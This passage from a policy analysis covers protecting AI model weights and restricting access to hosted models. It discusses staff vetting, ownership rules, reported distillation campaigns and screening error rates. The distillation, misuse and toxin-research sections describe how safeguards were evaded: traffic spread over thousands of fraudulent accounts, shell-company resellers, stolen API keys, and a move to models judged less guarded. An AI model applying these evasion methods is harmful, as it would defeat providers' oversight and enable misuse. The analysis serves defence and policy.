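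The goals Anthropic published in October 2026 show both the value and the weakness of such commitments. The company aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. It has built prototype environments cut off from outside networks, though it gave physical security less attention. It plans to run models in isolated environments soon, although in May it had doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. The goals are more specific than anything in SB 53 and seem to have led to real work. But Anthropic wrote the list, has not published all of it, decides whether it has met the target and can change the goals.

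A binding rule could require an outside audit against a fixed list such as RAND's 262 controls, but such a list would quickly become outdated, and companies may focus on meeting its requirements instead of countering the threat. SL3 seems the sensible place to start, because experts broadly agree about it and RAND considers it achievable within a year. Making SL5 a legal duty now would require companies to do something that nobody knows how to do.

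### Where to host the weights

BIS argued in 2025 that sending advanced models to any foreign country raises the risk of theft, even if the recipient is trustworthy and the country is an ally with good export controls. Each new site adds staff, suppliers and machines to secure. But BIS accepted that American developers may need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well.

Data protection law also encourages hosting weights abroad. The insurer wants the model in Frankfurt so that its claims stay in the EEA. If the US parent kept the weights at home for security and served Europe from there, the claims would have to cross the Atlantic instead, and the insurer would need a transfer tool. The weights are usually the greater national security concern, because a thief who steals them gets the whole model without the provider's safeguards, while a stolen log exposes some claimants.

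Germany is a fairly easy case because a court or regulator there can act against a careless data centre, and the US parent can inspect the site. In a high-risk country, the government itself may be the problem. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power against organisations on their own soil. Current chips aren't guaranteed to resist physical attack, so keeping the most capable models out of these countries is safer than relying on conditions. A developer can still serve customers there through an endpoint in another country, if the law permits.

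### Excluding foreign staff or vetting them

The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic shut out the company's foreign employees as well as its customers. Officials had already discussed barring foreign employees of American laboratories from advanced models, but dropped the idea from an executive order after companies objected, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Yet a week before the letter, a presidential memorandum had told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their models, and said this could include help with vetting staff.

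Excluding non-citizens has some justification. A government can put pressure on a citizen abroad by threatening relatives at home, and the employer may never hear of it. Nationality is also easier to check than loyalty. But it is a poor guide to who will steal, since an American with debts can take a bribe too. Exclusion would also harm the laboratories. Thiergart says that non-citizens make up a very high proportion of technical staff at American laboratories, and that some may be in critical positions and impossible to replace. Some of those people presumably work on security.

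Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of employee vetting, based on what each person can access. The lowest tier involves basic checks, while the highest involves verified interviews with the employee and with referees, close monitoring, and restrictions after the employee leaves. Only people in the top tier could enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and even they could not go in alone.

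The authors doubt that a private company can vet employees well enough to protect against a leading state, because it can't investigate people as a government can. Thiergart considers government clearance too slow for the AI industry, so it is not a ready substitute. Intelligence agencies could narrow the gap if they helped quickly. A company can also rely less on vetting when fewer people have access to the weights and nobody can access them alone. A rule that combines these measures therefore seems better than a ban based on citizenship. A government with specific evidence about an employee could still ask the company to remove that person's access.

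### Weights that are already public

None of this applies once a developer has published a model. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of weights that anyone can download, and the EU Code's security duties for a model end when it is published. In Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check a cryptographic signature before using a published model. This check shows whether someone has tampered with the file, but doesn't let the developer control who has it.

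The published models are capable. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the Chinese developer Moonshot reported that its open model Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 at rebuilding software projects from scratch, although it trailed the best American models overall. A rule that guards closed weights therefore protects only the advantage closed models still have over published ones. That advantage can be worth protecting, particularly in areas such as finding software flaws, but it shrinks each time someone publishes a better model.

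Governments could restrict the publication of model weights. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those that attackers use. Governments have to decide before the weights are released. Theft also has to be prevented in advance, because if a thief posts stolen weights online, a court can punish the thief and order websites to remove the files, but it can't retrieve the copies that people have already downloaded.

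## Can access rules prevent misuse and copying through an endpoint?

A customer can do harm with a hosted model even without access to its weights. One kind of harm is misuse, such as a criminal asking the model for help breaking into a company's network. The other is distillation, in which a rival developer trains its own model on the hosted model's answers. The rival's model usually gains some of the original's abilities but not its safeguards.

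A single answer may be enough for misuse, so the provider has to judge what each request is for. Distillation requires a very large number of answers, and each request may look harmless on its own. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt telling the model to act as an expert data analyst, which seems innocent until tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

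### What a provider can check

| Check | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Connections from an excluded country | Someone who connects through another country |
| Nationality | Citizens of excluded countries | Anyone else who means harm |
| Identity | People who won't say who they are, and banned users who return | False documents, and stolen logins for a real customer's account |
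| Ownership | Foreign subsidiaries of an excluded company | A company that hides its owner |
| Purpose | Openly harmful requests | A harmful aim behind an ordinary request |
| Volume of use | Very heavy use by one account | The same use spread over many accounts |
| Pattern of use | Similar or coordinated requests across accounts | Answers that someone else collected and sold |

Export law relies mostly on facts about the customer, such as its location, nationality or parent company. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 got past such checks, and Anthropic found them largely from how the accounts behaved.

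### Country lists and company ownership

Developers usually start with a list of supported countries. Anthropic's terms forbid use in certain regions, including China, and OpenAI's products are also unavailable there, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bans Chinese-owned entities* (2025). These are voluntary contract terms that go further than US export law, which has generally not treated remote use of software as an export.

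A Chinese company can get around a country list by opening an account through a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) aimed to close this gap. Since September 2025, the company has refused any organisation subject to control from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region. Anthropic argues that the law in their home countries can force these owners to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. If a Chinese group bought 51% of the Dutch insurer, the insurer would lose access to Claude, even if its claims handlers were still using it only to summarise accidents.

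Indirect ownership can be hard to measure. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Luxembourg, which owns 60% of a German manufacturer. The Chinese company's economic share of the manufacturer is 36%, but it can choose the holding company's directors and, through them, run the manufacturer. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify how to calculate indirect ownership. Its wording about control would probably cover the manufacturer anyway, but Anthropic would first have to trace the chain of ownership.

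TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that the rule could affect revenue in the hundreds of millions. This suggests that many Chinese-owned customers had been open about their identity, and the rule probably works well on those customers. It is less effective against companies willing to lie. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese developer MiniMax used a shell company with no obvious link to its parent to resell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

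### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Most of the detailed evidence on distillation comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. On 23 February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total to conduct exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a prompt and its answer. It counted more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

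In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* gives the alleged total as 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic described activity by seven companies.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts or method |
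|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 accounts at the daily peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 accounts in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No number given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 accounts in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 accounts |
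| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Bought records of other people's exchanges |
| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Ran its own reseller |

The Alibaba figures overlap with those in the June letter, so adding them together would double-count. The periods also differ too much to rank the totals. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average was more than three times as high if Moonshot's exchanges were spread over the full three months.

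A limit on each account's use achieves little when the traffic is spread across many accounts. The June letter's figures average about 26 exchanges a day per account over 45 days, which an office worker could easily match. Moonshot's ten-day operation sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six a day per account. Alibaba's later peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day was no more than about 860 per account. That would be odd for one person, but not for a business whose software calls the model automatically.

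To link accounts to companies, Anthropic compared IP addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure behind the requests. Some industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the activity with the company's published product plans.

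Some of the activity would be hard to recognise from the prompts alone, because they were genuine requests from real users. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed those customers Claude's answers and kept exchanges for training.

Checks at the endpoint cannot stop a company from buying records of other customers' exchanges with a model. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that these records may come from legitimate accounts. The original customer may have passed every check, and the provider plays no part in the later sale.

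### The dispute over the evidence

The evidence that the named companies collected answers on a large scale is fairly strong. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory, names six companies, all of which except StepFun are also in Anthropic's September report. The agencies may have relied partly on what American developers told them, so the advisory is not fully independent confirmation.

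It is much less clear how much the Chinese models depend on those answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of these companies' development. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than the companies collected. But some of the specific claims are hard to accept as stated.

The main dispute is over Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the Trump administration accused Moonshot that month of copying Anthropic's technology. The agencies later said Moonshot had used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Fable had been available for only about 18 days by then because it was suspended in June. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of Snorkel AI, thought it almost impossible to train so strong a model on Fable so quickly (SiliconANGLE, 2026).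 Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that other researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence. Anthropic's September report says Moonshot's campaign targeted its Opus models, and the attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu. Fable's answers might have helped Moonshot at the end of training, but they are unlikely to explain most of K3's ability.

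The advisory's dates for DeepSeek also conflict with the models' release dates. It says DeepSeek used models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Neither of those two models was out by mid-2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3, but only after the period the advisory gives.

The accused companies have said little. None of the three named in February had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. NDTV's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of "Illicitly" Accessing AI Models* reports that Alibaba had no comment on the June letter. Alibaba reportedly then banned its employees from using Claude.

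The Chinese government responded on the industry's behalf. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), a statement issued by China's Ministry of Commerce on 27 July, said that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis, and that Chinese models came out too soon after American ones for copying to explain them. It also accused the US of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. This objection has some merit, since distillation is common and developers on both sides train on material that others produced. But the statement does not mention the false accounts, which are much harder to defend as normal practice.

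### Penalties for distillation

Access rules failed to keep these companies out, so American policy has moved towards punishing them. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, published a memo promising to help developers fight large-scale distillation. Fudan University points out that the memo accepted legitimate distillation as an essential part of AI development. The State Department then accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax by name in a cable, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

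A House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would have the government identify companies in China and Russia that improperly extract results from American models. The government would then consider putting them on the Commerce Department's blacklist or imposing sanctions under emergency economic powers, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. In June, Senators Bill Hagerty and Andy Kim planned a similar amendment to the annual defence bill. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass the House bill.

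Sanctions can target conduct that no endpoint check would catch, such as buying records. They threaten Alibaba or Xiaomi, which do a lot of business abroad, more than they threaten a small developer that sells mainly in China. The government would also need stronger evidence about each company than the advisory's account of DeepSeek.

The agencies want American developers to improve detection and share what they find. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share some information, though Anthropic thinks antitrust rules make sharing harder.

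The agencies also recommend that developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. This could make stolen answers less useful without alerting the thief. It is also risky, because a wrongly suspected customer would not know that its answers had been altered. The Dutch insurer would complain if the provider blocked it by mistake, but if the provider made its summaries slightly worse, the insurer might pay the wrong amount on a claim.

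### Misuse that looks like ordinary use

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after finding them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The cases in its September report show how misuse gets past particular checks.

Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole API keys from companies they had broken into, and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking the rightful owner's identity would not have helped. An app studio in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps, and these personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service, and no individual conversation revealed that the studio was telling users they were talking to humans.

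Two other cases involved researchers who used Claude to study or redesign toxins. The work had plausible medical aims but could also have produced harmful substances. Anthropic's automated filter is designed to target known weapons, not new compounds with legitimate uses, so it let most of the work through. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 for breaking its rules on supported regions. Those rules gave it grounds to exclude people whose purpose it could not judge.

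The same list excludes a lot of harmless work. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

These cases do not show whether identity checks or regional blocks reduce misuse. A count of banned accounts includes only the accounts the provider found, and it can rise because misuse has increased or because detection has improved. A provider could learn more by introducing an identity check in some comparable countries before others and comparing the rates of confirmed misuse. It would also have to check whether users had moved to another provider.

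Zhipu's campaign is a small piece of evidence that actors blocked by one model's safeguards do move to other models. Zhipu first tried to extract Fable's cyber abilities, but gave up after Fable's safeguards degraded the results. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they judged their safeguards to be weaker. Fable's safeguards seem to have worked, but part of their effect was to shift Zhipu's efforts to other models.

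### Giving vetted organisations access first

A developer can also offer its most capable model only to organisations it has vetted. Anthropic has done this with its Mythos models through Project Glasswing, which it has extended to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. A bank or software company can then look for flaws in its own systems before attackers have an equally capable model.

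By September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that vetting would stop a determined attempt, because distillers could more easily target Anthropic's public models. Vetting also doesn't stop people who get access another way, as the data-labelling contractors did with Mythos Preview in April.

Anthropic now believes that only programmes for trusted users can safely provide the most advanced biological abilities. The toxin cases support this, because the institution behind a request can be better evidence of its purpose than the wording. But a small laboratory or a charity's only security specialist may be as trustworthy as a large company and have much more trouble proving it. A developer that chooses partners privately also decides who can defend themselves first.

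### What a small error rate does to a large service

Screening the public is much harder than vetting applicants, even with an equally accurate test. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a service has 500 million users and one in 100,000 intends serious harm. A test catches 95% of the harmful users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. A restricted programme applies the same test to 10,000 applicants, of whom 1% intend harm, because a dangerous model attracts such people.

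| | Public service | Restricted programme |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 500,000,000 | 10,000 |
| People who intend serious harm | 5,000 | 100 |
| Harmful people flagged | 4,750 | 95 |
| Lawful users wrongly flagged | 499,995 | About 10 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.9% | About 91% |

On the public service, more than 99 of every 100 flagged users have done nothing wrong, and the screening misses 250 harmful users. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each flag, one round of screening takes about 84,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for 50 people. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would help a lot, but the provider would still flag more than ten lawful users for each harmful one.

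A provider therefore can't reasonably ban everyone it flags. It could ask them for identification, or look for evidence that connects several accounts. Anthropic tries to attribute the activity behind resellers to a specific organisation before acting, instead of banning accounts one at a time. This should reduce mistakes, but innocent people can still be banned, because distillers mix their traffic with unrelated customers' requests. One reseller in Anthropic's February report managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

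### The personal data that checks create

Each check requires the provider to collect information about its users. A location check uses IP addresses, and an identity check may need a passport and a photo of the user's face. To recognise patterns, the provider has to keep prompts, or at least records of who sent them and when. Much of this is personal data, so a rule meant to control cross-border access to models also creates more data that is subject to the law on cross-border data transfers.

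The GDPR does not forbid these checks, because it allows a company to process data for a legitimate interest, such as preventing fraud, unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh it. But the company must collect no more data than it needs, so Anthropic's practice of requiring identification when it sees signs of abuse is easier to justify than checking everyone. In the hypothetical public service, that practice would mean about 505,000 identity checks instead of 500 million. Face recognition is harder to justify because the GDPR gives special protection to biometric data used to identify someone.

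The provider may also hire a specialist company to check users' identities. If a woman in Milan uploads her passport to an American chatbot and the provider sends it to a separate verification company in the US, that second step is a transfer, as is a foreign contractor's review of her prompts.

Log retention creates a more direct conflict between detecting misuse and protecting privacy. A provider that keeps logs only briefly might miss a slow campaign. Even the 30 days for which AWS can keep Fable 5 traffic would not cover all of the 45-day Alibaba campaign described in the June letter. But the insurer has good reason to want no retention at all, because engineers abroad can open its logs, which may contain claimants' medical histories. Zero retention can also hide someone designing a toxin, and Anthropic lists the abuse of such arrangements among the ways that state-linked researchers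 avoided its controls.

Anthropic's report also shows how much a provider can learn from its users' prompts. One user, probably connected to the Chinese military, asked what he thought was Moonshot's model to analyse surveillance footage of a person in Chengdu. Moonshot had forwarded the request to Claude, and Anthropic described it publicly. Neither the user nor the person in the footage chose to have an American company learn about it. Xiaomi's forwarded sessions included names and contact details of hundreds of users, in at least a dozen languages.

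A vetted business may be able to offer an alternative to long retention, such as keeping its own logs in the EEA and agreeing to produce them if the provider has specific grounds for suspicion. This would help little if the business itself were misusing or copying the model, so it suits a regulated insurer better than a new customer with no history.

### Users who switch to open-weight models

If a provider demands a passport, a user can instead download an open model and run it without anyone's permission. The model's developer can't check the user's location, limit the number of prompts or read the logs. Access rules can't stop people from getting capabilities that an open model such as Kimi K3 already provides well, and they may encourage alternatives. Free Malaysia Today attributes some of the growth of China's own models to the absence of American ones.

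Hindustan Times' *How China is threatening US national security through AI theft* cites an unnamed source close to Anthropic, who estimated in mid-2026 that China was six to nine months behind the US in advanced AI and would be more than 18 months behind without distillation. The first figure is more believable because anyone can compare released models, though the gap varies by task. Anthropic has an interest in the second figure, because it makes distillation look decisive, and nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have achieved without distillation.

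Even a six-month delay can be valuable if people use the time. For example, Glasswing's members can repair software flaws before attackers can download a model that finds them. Delay helps less against dangers that can't be fixed quickly, such as better help with designing toxins. If distillation shortens the delay, preventing distillation would lengthen it for every kind of misuse.

Open-weight models are also not yet a complete substitute. Criminals and state-linked groups stole keys and used resellers to reach Claude when they could have downloaded another model. Moonshot makes one of the best open models but still sent some of its own customers' requests to Claude, apparently partly to collect the answers.

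The provider of a hosted model can also see how it is used, so it can close an account, warn the victims and give evidence to the police. Anthropic could describe a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations because the group had used Claude to run much of it. Anthropic would have seen nothing if the group had used a model on its own machines. Strict access rules can therefore push attackers towards private copies and reduce what providers know about them. For abilities that people can already download, this favours checks that respond to suspicious behaviour over excluding whole countries.
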